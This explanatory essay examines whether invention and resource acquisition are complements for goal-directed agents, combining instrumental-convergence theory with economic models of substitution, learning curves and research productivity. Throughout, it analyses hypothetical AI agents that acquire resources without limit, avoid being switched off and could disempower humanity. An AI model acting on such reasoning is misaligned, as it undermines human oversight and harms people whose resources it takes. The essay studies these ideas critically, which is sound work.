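# Complementarity between technological capability and physical resources for goal-directed agents

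## Invention and resource acquisition as instrumental goals

An agent can usually serve its goal better either by improving its technology, so that the inputs it already has go further, or by acquiring more inputs, such as compute (processing power), energy and matter. The claim that technological capability and physical resources are complements rather than alternatives rests on the idea that invention uses up resources and then makes further resources more useful than they were. If this is right, an agent with almost any goal has a stronger reason to acquire resources as it grows more capable. The claim appears mostly in work on how very capable artificial agents would behave, though much of the theory and method for testing it comes from economics.

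### Agents and instrumental goals

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system in nearly the same way, and added that it makes no difference whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In the usual formal version, the agent has a utility function, which scores how desirable each possible outcome is, and probabilities that represent its beliefs. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, this is an assumption about how the agent chooses means, and it leaves the agent's ends completely open.

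Saying that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand for this pattern of choice. How well the shorthand suits real machines is disputed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system under study. If so, reasoning about goal-directed agents applies to a real system only to the extent that the model fits it.

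Goal-directedness is also different from capability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's actual performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than chance, so a weak system can still score 1. The distinction matters here because the complementarity claim concerns an agent whose capability grows while its goal stays the same. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis.

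An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. People already use computers for this task to set records. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the technology publication StorageReview and the memory maker Micron computed 314 trillion digits on a single server in nearly 110 days, beating the April 2025 record of 300 trillion. StorageReview says the run used about 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 13.7 per trillion digits.

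An agent whose only final goal is to compute as many digits as it can needs processors to do the arithmetic, power to run them and disks to hold the results. A faster algorithm would let it compute more digits, and being switched off would stop it from computing any. So it has reason to acquire hardware and electricity, find faster algorithms and avoid being switched off, but only as means to computing more digits.

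Most of the items on that list would be useful to an agent with a different final goal. An agent that plays chess or makes paperclips also needs to keep running and gains from power and better methods. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation about a machine that is set to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers) and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. Bostrom calls the general pattern the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

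The thesis is about most goals, so it allows exceptions. Tarsney makes "most" precise by imagining an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome. An instrumental goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. Exceptions are easy to construct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, but thinks such cases are of little relevance to most real systems.

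### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In Omohundro's account, the pattern has a physical basis because anything an agent does, whether computing or building, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) therefore describes a rational agent as a device "for converting resources into expected utility". More of these resources means better results for almost any goal. Omohundro derives four drives from this: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. They lead the agent to do the same tasks with the same resources but less waste, keep itself running, acquire more resources, and find new ways to increase its utility.

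The word "drive" is slightly misleading. Omohundro used it in *The basic AI drives* (2008) to mean only "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the term because it suggests the kind of inner urge people feel. He remarks that filling in a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

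Technology falls under more than one of the four drives. The summary of Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) puts better algorithms, data compression and atomically precise structures under efficiency, and new algorithms, devices and processes under creativity. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) puts some technology under resource acquisition, including new methods for using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy. A working fusion reactor is both an invention and a large new supply of energy, so the line between inventing and acquiring was never very sharp, even in the work that first listed them separately.

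Omohundro also proposed a rule for dividing resources among uses, the resource balance principle. His example is a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a little more heart would do more good than a little more lung, the body should give up some lung for heart. The best design is the one where a bit more of either would help equally, or in economists' terms, where their marginal values are equal. By the same principle, an agent that must divide its energy between research and gathering more energy should do some of each, until the last unit spent on either does the same good. The exception is an agent for which one of the two is better however much it spends. An exclusive choice therefore looks unlikely. But the principle covers only how to divide effort at a given moment, not whether progress in research will later make gathering energy more or less worthwhile.

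Bostrom's 2012 list of instrumental goals has five entries: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Technological perfection, at its simplest, means seeking "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs ...". A software agent might look for algorithms that run its mental functions faster on the same hardware. An agent that builds things might look for engineering methods that use less material and energy, or that let it make a wider range of structures.

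An agent must weigh the benefit of a new technology against the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with what the agent already has. Even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it or because development would take too many resources. "Technological perfection" therefore means the technology worth having by the agent's own standards, after accounting for the effort and resources it requires.

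According to Bostrom, resource acquisition is a common instrumental goal "for much the same reasons" as technological perfection, since both help with physical construction. This raises a difficulty, because when two things serve the same purpose, plenty of one can often make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a household that insulates its roof buys less fuel.

### Could invention take the place of acquisition?

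Suppose the pi-computing agent has 1,000 kilowatt-hours of energy and, for simplicity, that energy is its only constraint and the energy needed per digit stays constant however long the run. At StorageReview's rate, it can compute about 73 trillion digits. Obtaining another 1,000 kilowatt-hours or finding a method that halves the energy per digit would serve its goal equally well, since either would raise the total to about 146 trillion, but the new method would not require taking anyone else's electricity.

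This offers some hope that a sufficiently inventive agent might simply keep learning to do more with what it has. The pi records lend some support to this idea, since the 314-trillion-digit run used one server, while the earlier record used a storage cluster that needed more power and cooling. Bostrom considers the related idea that a superintelligence with no competitors would see no reason to gather resources beyond some modest level, perhaps enough to run its mind and some virtual reality. He calls this "entirely unwarranted", mainly because he expects mature technology to give basic resources more uses and make them easier to collect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the physicist Frank Tipler for a different argument for hope, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

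Once the agent has found the better method, however, another 1,000 kilowatt-hours would bring it 146 trillion more digits, up from 73 trillion before the discovery. The invention substituted for the extra electricity, but it also doubled the number of digits that extra electricity could produce. An agent that takes both routes ends up with 292 trillion digits, whereas adding the two separate gains to its starting point would give only 219 trillion. Technology and energy are complements in this case, meaning that more of one raises the marginal value of the other, at least if each further digit is worth as much as the last.

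### The argument in three steps

The argument that invention cannot replace acquisition, set out in full, goes like this:

1. Invention needs resources.
2. Invention raises the value of resources.
3. So a more capable agent has a stronger reason to acquire resources.

In Omohundro's account, every computation takes some space, time, matter and energy, so invention trivially needs resources. The argument needs the stronger claim that additional resources bring additional invention, or bring it sooner. If the pi-computing agent could find every worthwhile algorithm using idle time on a server it already owned, its research would use resources but give it no reason to get more. The argument therefore depends largely on how far better thinking can substitute for more compute and more experiments. It also depends on there being something left to invent. At technological maturity, the point at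 which no further invention would improve much on existing technology, research stops being a reason to acquire anything.

Omohundro observes that an agent spends resources on an efficiency gain once and benefits from it for the rest of its existence. The agent therefore has reason to make the improvement early. This both supports and weakens the argument, because early improvements justify spending a lot of resources, but an agent that has done most of its inventing has already spent most of the resources it needs for invention.

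The premise that invention raises the value of resources must be about marginal value, because an invention can leave an agent far better off and still make the next unit of energy worth less to it. Suppose the pi-computing agent only wants to compute exactly 314 trillion digits. A method that halves the energy per digit lets it finish with half the electricity, which makes the other half nearly useless to it. The premise holds only if further output stays valuable enough to the agent that the gain in output per unit of resources outweighs any decline in the value of each additional unit of output.

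Inventions can shift demand from one resource to another. Newer lighting technologies, for example, made whale oil less valuable, whatever their effect on the value of energy. To support a conclusion about resource acquisition in general, the premise that invention makes resources more valuable must therefore hold for generic resources, the inputs such as energy and matter that nearly every technology uses. It must also hold on balance over a long run of inventions, because some save a resource while others create new uses for it.

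Either premise can hold without the other. An agent might need enormous laboratories to develop a technology but very few resources afterward, in which case it would acquire resources for a while and then stop. Or it might need almost no resources to make its discoveries, and only then find every star worth acquiring. If both premises hold, invention and resource acquisition reinforce each other, because resources help the agent develop technology and that technology makes further resources more valuable.

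Even then the conclusion takes further support. A rise in what resources are worth gives a stronger reason to acquire them only if the cost of getting them has not risen as much, and only if no better use of the agent's effort has turned up in the meantime, such as another round of invention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows how little follows from the bare idea that more is better. Let A be the set of plans open to an agent now, and B a larger set that includes everything in A at no extra cost. Write V*(A) for the best expected value the agent can reach with the plans in A. Then, with the goal and the circumstances unchanged,

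V*(B) ≥ V*(A).

Having more options never lowers the best result an agent can attain, but it may not raise it either. Acquiring resources also never just adds options. It takes time, changes the agent's surroundings, and may provoke other parties to respond. Bostrom accepts that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find it not worth the effort, and that an agent that starts after equally powerful rivals have secured everything within reach may find nothing left to collect.

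An agent can have a reason to acquire resources without acting on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims, that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he notes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument he targets, that power-seeking machines would permanently disempower humanity, also requires them to pursue power to an extreme extent, and he finds that leading defences of convergence don't establish anything that strong. The three-step argument is more modest, since its conclusion is only that the reason to acquire resources grows. It would take a separate argument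 to show that the reason grows large, or that it outweighs whatever else the agent cares about.

Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to convergence, defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he also proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. If an agent can choose either a laboratory or a mine, for example, it may be impossible to tell which gives it more power without knowing its final goal. If technology and resources are complements, the lack of a ranking matters less, because an agent that took the laboratory would then value the mine more.

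## What it means for technology and resources to be complements

*Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) follows the economist Francis Edgeworth in defining complements as things that raise each other's marginal value. It contrasts this with the standard definition from price theory, under which two inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one makes people use less of the other. Edgeworth's definition also applies to an agent that digs its own ore and designs its own smelters and so may never encounter prices, because it requires only the agent's goal and some way to tell more from less.

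Amounts of technology are harder to compare than amounts of energy. For example, it is unclear whether a fusion reactor is more technology than a vaccine. One way to handle this is to compare sets of methods, so that an agent has more technology if it knows every method it knew before and at least one new one. Some pairs of sets can't be ranked this way, but the mathematics that Milgrom and Roberts use allows for that.

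### A test for all-or-nothing inventions

Kilowatt-hours come in small amounts, whereas an agent usually either has an invention or doesn't. For such cases, write v for how well a situation serves the agent's goal. A technology and a batch of resources are complements if

v(both) + v(neither) > v(technology alone) + v(resources alone).

Rearranging the terms gives v(both) − v(resources alone) > v(technology alone) − v(neither). The invention therefore benefits an agent more if it already has the extra resources. Mathematicians call a function with this property supermodular. Milgrom and Roberts write ≥ instead of >, which includes the case where neither the technology nor the resources affect the gain from the other. They noted in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) that the method doesn't require functions to be smooth or convex. The method can therefore handle inventions that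 an agent either has or lacks entirely.

The pi-computing agent passes the test if every digit is worth the same, since 292 trillion + 73 trillion digits is more than 146 trillion + 146 trillion.

Complementarity is also symmetric. If a better method makes electricity more valuable, more electricity makes the better method more valuable by the same amount. Halving the energy per digit gives the agent 73 trillion more digits if it has 1,000 kilowatt-hours and 146 trillion more if it has 2,000.

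In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) applies this symmetry to invention when labour is scarce. A shortage of workers makes a technology less valuable if the technology raises the marginal product of labour (the extra output from one more worker), and more valuable if the technology lowers that product. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who suggests that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India because wages were lower there and saving labour brought less gain. An agent short of energy would likewise have less reason to develop technology that complements energy, and more reason to develop technology that substitutes for it.

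Complementarity can also make an agent want two things together when it wants neither alone. Suppose the pi-computing agent must give up something it values as much as 100 trillion digits to get the better method, and the same again to get the extra electricity. Either one alone adds 73 trillion digits, which leaves the agent 27 trillion worse off. Both together add 219 trillion, more than the 200 trillion it gives up, so the agent should take both. Milgrom and Roberts use this kind of case to explain why firms outside Japan often got little from copying one Japanese management practice at a time, while some that copied many at once did well. An agent's lack of interest in more electricity today is therefore weak evidence about what it will want after its next discovery.

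### Complements that compete for one budget

Technology and resources can be complements even when effort an agent spends on one leaves less for the other. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort, each unit produces either one unit of technology (A) or one unit of a resource (R), and output is A×R. A 5–5 split gives an output of 25, a 9–1 split gives 9, and putting all the effort into either one gives 0.

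Now suppose that output is A+R instead. Every split of effort gives 10. Each unit of effort spent on technology is still a unit not spent on the resource, but having more of one no longer increases how much output an extra unit of the other adds. So whether technology and the resource are complements depends on how they combine to produce output, not on whether research and mining compete for the same effort.

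However, the budget does affect what the agent will do. Milgrom and Roberts show that when something makes one complement more attractive, the agent's best choice includes at least as much of every complement as before. This result assumes that having more of one complement never forces the agent to have less of another. A fixed budget violates that assumption, because the agent can afford 9 units of technology with 1 of the resource, or 1 with 9, but not 9 of each.

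If research becomes twice as productive in the earlier example, where output is A×R, each unit of research effort produces two units of technology. With 5 units of effort on research and 5 on resources, the agent has A = 10 and R = 5, for an output of 50. Another unit of the resource would add 10 to output, up from 5 before. Another unit of research effort would also add 10, because it produces two units of technology that add 5 each, so the best split is still 5–5. The agent's reason to acquire resources has doubled in absolute terms but hasn't changed relative to its reason to do more research.

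So complementarity can make a unit of resources worth more to the agent without shifting any of its effort towards acquiring resources. How much it acquires also depends on whether its total effort is fixed. In this example, an agent whose total effort grows from 10 units to 20 would double the effort it puts into both technology and resources.

### One input and a curved goal

So far, the pi-computing agent has valued every digit equally. Suppose it instead values the logarithm of the number of digits, so that every doubling is equally good. The supermodular test then compares log 292 + log 73 with log 146 + log 146, which are equal. The better method no longer makes extra electricity more valuable to the agent, even though the hardware and the algorithm haven't changed.

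Goal curvature, written γ, measures how fast the value of further output falls as output Y grows. The standard assumption is that one more unit is worth Y^(−γ). At γ = 0, the goal is linear and every unit is worth the same. At γ = 1, the goal is logarithmic and doubling output halves the value of the next unit. At γ = 2, doubling output cuts that value to a quarter.

With one input and output Y = AR, one more unit of the resource produces A more units of output, each worth (AR)^(−γ). The marginal value of the resource is therefore

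A × (AR)^(−γ) = A^(1−γ) × R^(−γ).

Doubling A multiplies the marginal value of the resource by 2^(1−γ), so the marginal value doubles at γ = 0, stays the same at γ = 1 and halves at γ = 2. Technology and the resource are complements in this model when γ is below 1 and substitutes when γ is above 1.

Researchers use this simple model to study AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, multiply the quality of an AI firm's algorithms by the amount of compute it has. They call the product effective compute, which is equivalent to A×R. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. By their figures, the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 on a basic measure of prediction error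 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

If the output is effective compute and A has risen 700-fold since 2019, a unit of compute would be worth 700 times as much as in 2019 to an agent with a linear goal. It would be worth about 26 times as much to an agent with γ = 0.5, the same as before to one with a logarithmic goal, and only 1/700 as much to one with γ = 2. All of these agents would be better off with the new algorithms, but they would differ greatly in how much more compute they wanted. Which goals have which curvature is a separate question.

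### Skill and a resource together

An agent usually needs both an amount L of its own thought or work and an amount R of materials and energy. B and A measure how productive technology makes L and R, respectively. A skill-raising invention increases B, for example by letting the agent plan its experiments better. A resource-saving invention increases A, for example by getting more from each kilowatt-hour.

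How much the agent gains from either skill or the resource depends on how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. In the model Whitfill and Wu use, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising firm raises its compute per worker by σ%. At σ = 0 the firm can't replace any labour with compute, and as σ goes to infinity the two become interchangeable.

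An example from Cunningham and colleagues illustrates a low σ. A system needs two processes, and the compute they use adds up, so overall efficiency E follows 1/E = 1/E₁ + 1/E₂, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. If both processes start at efficiency 1, E is 0.5. Making one of them ten times as efficient raises E to 0.91, and making it infinitely efficient raises E only to 1, because the other process still uses as much compute as before.

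The usual formula for output with a constant σ is

Y = [a(BL)^((σ−1)/σ) + b(AR)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where a and b are fixed weights. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down and a simple product of powers, called the Cobb–Douglas function, takes its place.) Write s_L for the percentage by which output rises when L rises by 1%, and s_R for the same thing with R. These are the output shares of skill and the resource. They add up to 1, because doubling both inputs doubles output.

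Differentiating Y with respect to R gives the marginal product of the resource, and multiplying by Y^(−γ), the value of a unit of output, gives its marginal value:

b × A^(1−1/σ) × R^(−1/σ) × Y^(1/σ−γ).

Both results follow from this line. B appears in it only through Y. A 1% skill-raising invention raises Y by s_L%, so it changes the marginal value of the resource by

s_L(1/σ − γ)%.

A appears both directly and through Y. A 1% resource-saving invention contributes (1 − 1/σ)% directly and, because it raises Y by s_R%, another s_R(1/σ − γ)% through output. The total is

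[1 − (1 − s_R)/σ − γ·s_R]%.

If the resource does all the work, s_R is 1 and this shrinks to (1 − γ)%, as in the one-input model. With s_R = 0.3, so that skill accounts for 70% of output at the margin, a 1% invention changes the marginal value of the resource like this:

| Invention | σ | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-raising | 0.5 | +1.40% | +0.70% | 0 |
| Skill-raising | 2 | +0.35% | −0.35% | −1.05% |
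| Resource-saving | 0.5 | −0.40% | −0.70% | −1.00% |
| Resource-saving | 2 | +0.65% | +0.35% | +0.05% |

When skill and the resource substitute poorly for each other (σ = 0.5), an agent that gets better at thinking soon runs short of things to apply its thinking to, so resources become more valuable to it unless its goal is quite strongly curved. Making each unit of the resource go further has the opposite effect. The agent then has more effective energy than its thinking can use well, so the next kilowatt-hour is worth less to it, even if its goal is linear. At σ = 2 the pattern reverses. Energy that goes further can replace some thinking, which keeps energy valuable, while better thinking can replace some energy.

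For an agent with a logarithmic goal, one kind of invention makes a resource more valuable and the other makes it less valuable, at both values of σ in the table. Whether "technology" makes a resource more valuable can therefore depend on the kind of invention.

When both kinds of invention arrive together, though, σ drops out. Adding the two formulas for a 1% improvement in each gives exactly (1 − γ)%, whatever the shares, because improving both by 1% raises all output by 1%. An agent whose technology improves evenly can therefore be described by the one-input model, where only the curvature of its goal matters.

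Acemoglu's 2010 paper derives the same conditions for labour and capital without assuming a curved goal. In his model the curvature comes from a third input, such as land or entrepreneurial skill, that stays fixed while labour and capital grow. An agent with a linear goal can therefore behave as though its goal were curved because another input is scarce. His version corresponds to values of γ from 0 to just below 1. In that range, a resource-saving invention can't lower the resource's marginal value when σ is at least 1. It can when the goal is more strongly curved. For example, at σ = 2 and s_R = 0.3, it does so whenever γ is above about 2.2.

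Acemoglu also shows that with a Cobb–Douglas function, which is very common in economics, better technology always raises the marginal product of labour. Anyone who models an agent with this function has therefore assumed from the start that technology and resources are complements in production.

### "Gross substitutes" that raise each other's value

Economists call two inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu use the terms this way for compute and labour in AI research, where their two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1. In this production function, with a linear goal, a 1% rise in skill raises the marginal value of the resource by about s_L/σ percent. This is positive for every finite σ, so more skill makes the resource more useful at the margin even when the two are gross substitutes.

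We can check this with numbers by giving skill and the resource equal weights (a = b = 0.5), setting A = B = 1, and starting with one unit of each. The marginal product of the resource is then 0.5 whatever σ is. Quadrupling skill raises it to 1.28 at σ = 0.5 and to 0.75 at σ = 2. More skill therefore raises the resource's marginal product even when the two are gross substitutes, though by less.

The word "gross" refers to spending. Suppose an agent has a fixed budget of 10, thought and the resource both cost 1 per unit, and it buys 5 of each. Then the price of thought halves. At σ = 0.5 the agent buys more of the resource, about 5.9 units, while at σ = 2 it buys less, about 3.3 units. Thought and the resource are still complements by Edgeworth's definition at σ = 2, because more thought makes each unit of the resource more productive. They are not complements by the definition from price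 theory, because the agent buys less of the resource when thought gets cheaper. The agent can have a stronger reason to acquire the resource and still acquire less of it, because thought has become an even better buy.

A more curved goal can make gross substitutes into substitutes in Edgeworth's sense as well. Skill-raising invention lowers the marginal value of the resource whenever the goal's curvature, γ, is above 1/σ. The curvature must therefore be above 0.5 when σ = 2, and above 2 when σ = 0.5.

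### New uses, and the limits of the model

A use-adding invention changes neither A nor B, but lets the agent use a resource for something it couldn't before. Suppose the agent has a single use for energy, worth √R if it spends R units on it, and then discovers a separate use that is just as good. It does best to split its energy evenly between the two, for a total value of 2√(R/2), or √(2R). The marginal value of energy rises by about 41%. This happens quite generally, because a worthwhile new use draws some energy away from the old one, which raises the marginal value of the energy left there. This assumes that the value of the new use adds to the value of the old one. If both uses only supply more of the same output, and the agent has little interest in more of it, goal curvature can cancel the increase in marginal value.

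Other inventions move a task from one input to another. Acemoglu gives an example in which θ measures how far capital has replaced labour in performing tasks. Raising θ from 0.75 to 0.8, with the amounts of labour and capital unchanged, lowers the marginal product of labour by a fifth and raises that of capital by about 7%. Physical resources could be replaced in the same way, as when a computer simulation uses compute to do the work of a physical test and its materials. Neither formula covers this, because in both an invention only makes an input more productive at the tasks it already performs.

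An agent also partly chooses which inventions it makes. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two forces that affect this choice in an economy. High prices encourage inventions that use scarce inputs, but inventions that use abundant inputs have a larger market. The strength of each force depends on σ. An agent acting alone has no market, but it would still weigh a resource's scarcity against how much of it an invention could be applied to. The formulas take each invention as given and don't predict which one comes next.

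They also hold only for small changes, because the output shares shift as technology improves. In the example with equal weights and σ = 0.5, raising the agent's thought from 1 unit to 100 raises the marginal product of the resource from 0.5 to 1.96, and it can never exceed 2. Skill's share of output falls from 50% to about 1%, so further skill-raising inventions hardly affect the value of the resource. At σ = 2, the same increase in thought raises the marginal product to 2.75, and it has no upper limit. If a long run of inventions at σ = 0.5 is resource-saving instead, the resource's share shrinks towards zero, and each further 1% improvement lowers the resource's marginal value by nearly 1%, even for an agent with a linear goal.

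The value of σ may not be constant either. Whitfill and Wu list the constant-σ function among their simplifying assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues say it is not obvious what form the real function for AI research takes, since it depends on poorly understood matters such as how humans and AI systems differ. They also report an estimate that training algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scales. If that is right, A isn't independent of R, because better algorithms do more for those who already have a lot of compute. This would make algorithms and compute stronger complements than A×R implies.

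For software agents, the assumption most likely to fail is that thought and resources are separate inputs. Whitfill and Wu put the number of AI researchers a firm can run at A×K/c, where K is the firm's compute for running models and c is the compute each researcher uses. Thinking is therefore a use of compute. If all of the agent's thinking runs on compute, and the agent can move compute freely between thinking and everything else, then doubling its compute doubles both inputs and therefore output. The two-input model reduces to the one-input model, with compute as the only input. An invention that raises output by 1%, whether by improving the agent's thinking or by saving compute elsewhere, changes the marginal value of compute by (1 − γ)%. How well thinking can replace compute in its other uses no longer matters directly, because the agent needs compute for both.

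## Why invention uses compute, energy and matter

Most of the examples so far assume that inventions take no resources to produce. An agent that makes its own inventions has to use some, and the first step of the argument holds to the extent that more compute, energy or matter would let it invent more, or sooner.

### Thinking and testing

A software agent thinks by running on processors that draw power. The hardware needed for a given amount of thinking has fallen quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. They estimate that efficiency improves roughly tenfold a year and that the hardware for running models grows roughly 2.5-fold, which together would allow 25 times as many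 copies of an equally able model each year. More hardware therefore still increases the total amount of thinking, even though efficiency improves much faster.

This gives the agent a reason to acquire hardware only if the hardware it already has is busy.

Thinking can't settle every question about the world, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI thinking to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because much of the research in those fields can be done by reasoning or simulation. They expect a smaller speedup in high-energy particle physics and drug development, where researchers need expensive or slow experiments.

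Simulation can replace some of those experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold mainly gives the final structure, while experiments also let researchers look more closely at other properties that matter for drugs.

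Better reasoning can also make a test unnecessary. Bostrom notes that in formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value, so an agent that is sure enough of a result has no reason to run the experiment. A very capable agent might skip many tests that human researchers would need, but it would probably also think of more hypotheses worth testing. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

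Some tests, such as human drug trials, mostly take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a model, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which a growing population of AI researchers first does the work that can run in parallel, then waits for experiments that must happen one after another. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast. An agent in that position has reason to start other projects while it waits, but little reason to acquire more resources for the stalled one.

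### Building, and learning by building

A design does nothing until someone builds it. Solar panels already exist, for example, but MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using them to raise humanity's energy use 100-fold would take about 20 billion tons of copper at current rates of use. Known and estimated deposits come to about 6.6 billion tons. (They expect that better mining could reach much poorer ores, and that better panels might need less copper.)

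Building can also be part of inventing, because many technologies get cheaper as people make more of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts that Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building an aircraft of a given design fell as a power of the total number produced. He attributed the labour savings to better tools and to workers' growing experience with the manufacturing process and materials.

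This pattern is called Wright's law. In the notation of *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), if a unit costs c₀ when cumulative production is z₀, then when cumulative production reaches z it costs

c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α).

The exponent α measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), called the learning rate.

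*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives a learning rate of about 26.7% for solar modules, which makes α about 0.45. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* gives nearly the same rate, 26% for 1976 to 2025, and a module price of about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025. At the 26.7% rate, one doubling of cumulative production would lower that price to about $0.066 per watt, and a second would lower it to about $0.048. To halve the price, cumulative production would have to reach 4.7 times its current level. The resources needed for each further improvement grow quickly because every doubling requires as much new production as all previous production combined.

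All of this assumes that production causes the fall in cost. If costs instead fell by a steady percentage each year for reasons unrelated to production, while production also grew by a steady percentage, a graph of cost against cumulative production would still follow Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that cumulative production has tended to grow fairly smoothly, so Wright's law and a time trend make similar predictions and are hard to tell apart.

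The Second World War provides a better test, because United States demand for military equipment depended largely on the war rather than on costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, conclude that production experience and outside technological progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs. If the same were true of solar modules, doubling production would by itself cut the price by about 14%, rather than 27%.

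*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak et al., 2018) found that research and development lowered the cost of solar modules the most. Economies of scale contributed nearly as much after 2001, and learning by doing contributed less. This weakens the case for learning by doing, but economies of scale also use a lot of resources because they depend on large production volumes. An agent might do some of its learning in simulation instead of in physical production, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for robot manufacturing.

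### Why research effort keeps growing

The history of research so far suggests that an agent would still need substantial compute, energy and matter for new inventions, even after devoting a lot to research early on. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

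These researcher numbers are calculated from spending. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of the main semiconductor firms and equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of a highly educated worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Chip density grew by a steady 35% or so a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort achieved only an eighteenth as much by the end. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year on average, halving about every ten years.

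The size of the fall depends on which spending is counted. It ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold across narrower and broader measures for the industry. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number largely reflects Intel's growth.

As with chips, research productivity for crop yields has fallen, by about 5% a year according to the working paper. New fields do open up, as electric power followed steam, but in the United States they have not fully made up for the decline in older ones. If they had, research productivity across the whole economy would have held steady. Instead, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen by a factor of 23.

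It is harder to tell whether an agent would need more physical resources to keep up. Research spending covers equipment and materials as well as salaries, so converting all of it into an equivalent number of researchers hides how much of the increase was physical. An agent that became much better at thinking might supply the extra effort by thinking alone.

### A research function with physical inputs

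MacAskill and Moorhouse have a simple way to model this. They write C for cognitive labour, meaning thought from humans or AI systems, and P for physical labour and equipment. Research effort S is then

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

If C rises a thousandfold and P stays fixed, S rises only about 126-fold, because 1,000^0.7 ≈ 126. A thousandfold increase in S would also require a thousand times as much physical labour and equipment.

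Thinking and equipment are complements in this function. After thinking increases a thousandfold, another unit of equipment adds 126 times as much research effort as it did before, while another unit of thinking adds only about an eighth as much as it did before. An agent that wants more research, and has become very good at thinking but still has its old laboratory, therefore has a much stronger reason to improve the laboratory.

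Effort is not the same as progress. In the full model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

S^0.75 × A^(−2.4),

where A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers who work at the same time and duplicate each other's results. The exponent −2.4 comes from estimates by Bloom and colleagues and represents ideas getting harder to find. With these numbers, each time technology doubles, researchers need about nine times as much effort to keep up the same rate of growth. If thinking and equipment grow together, the agent needs nine times as much of each. With fixed equipment, it needs about 24 times as much thinking.

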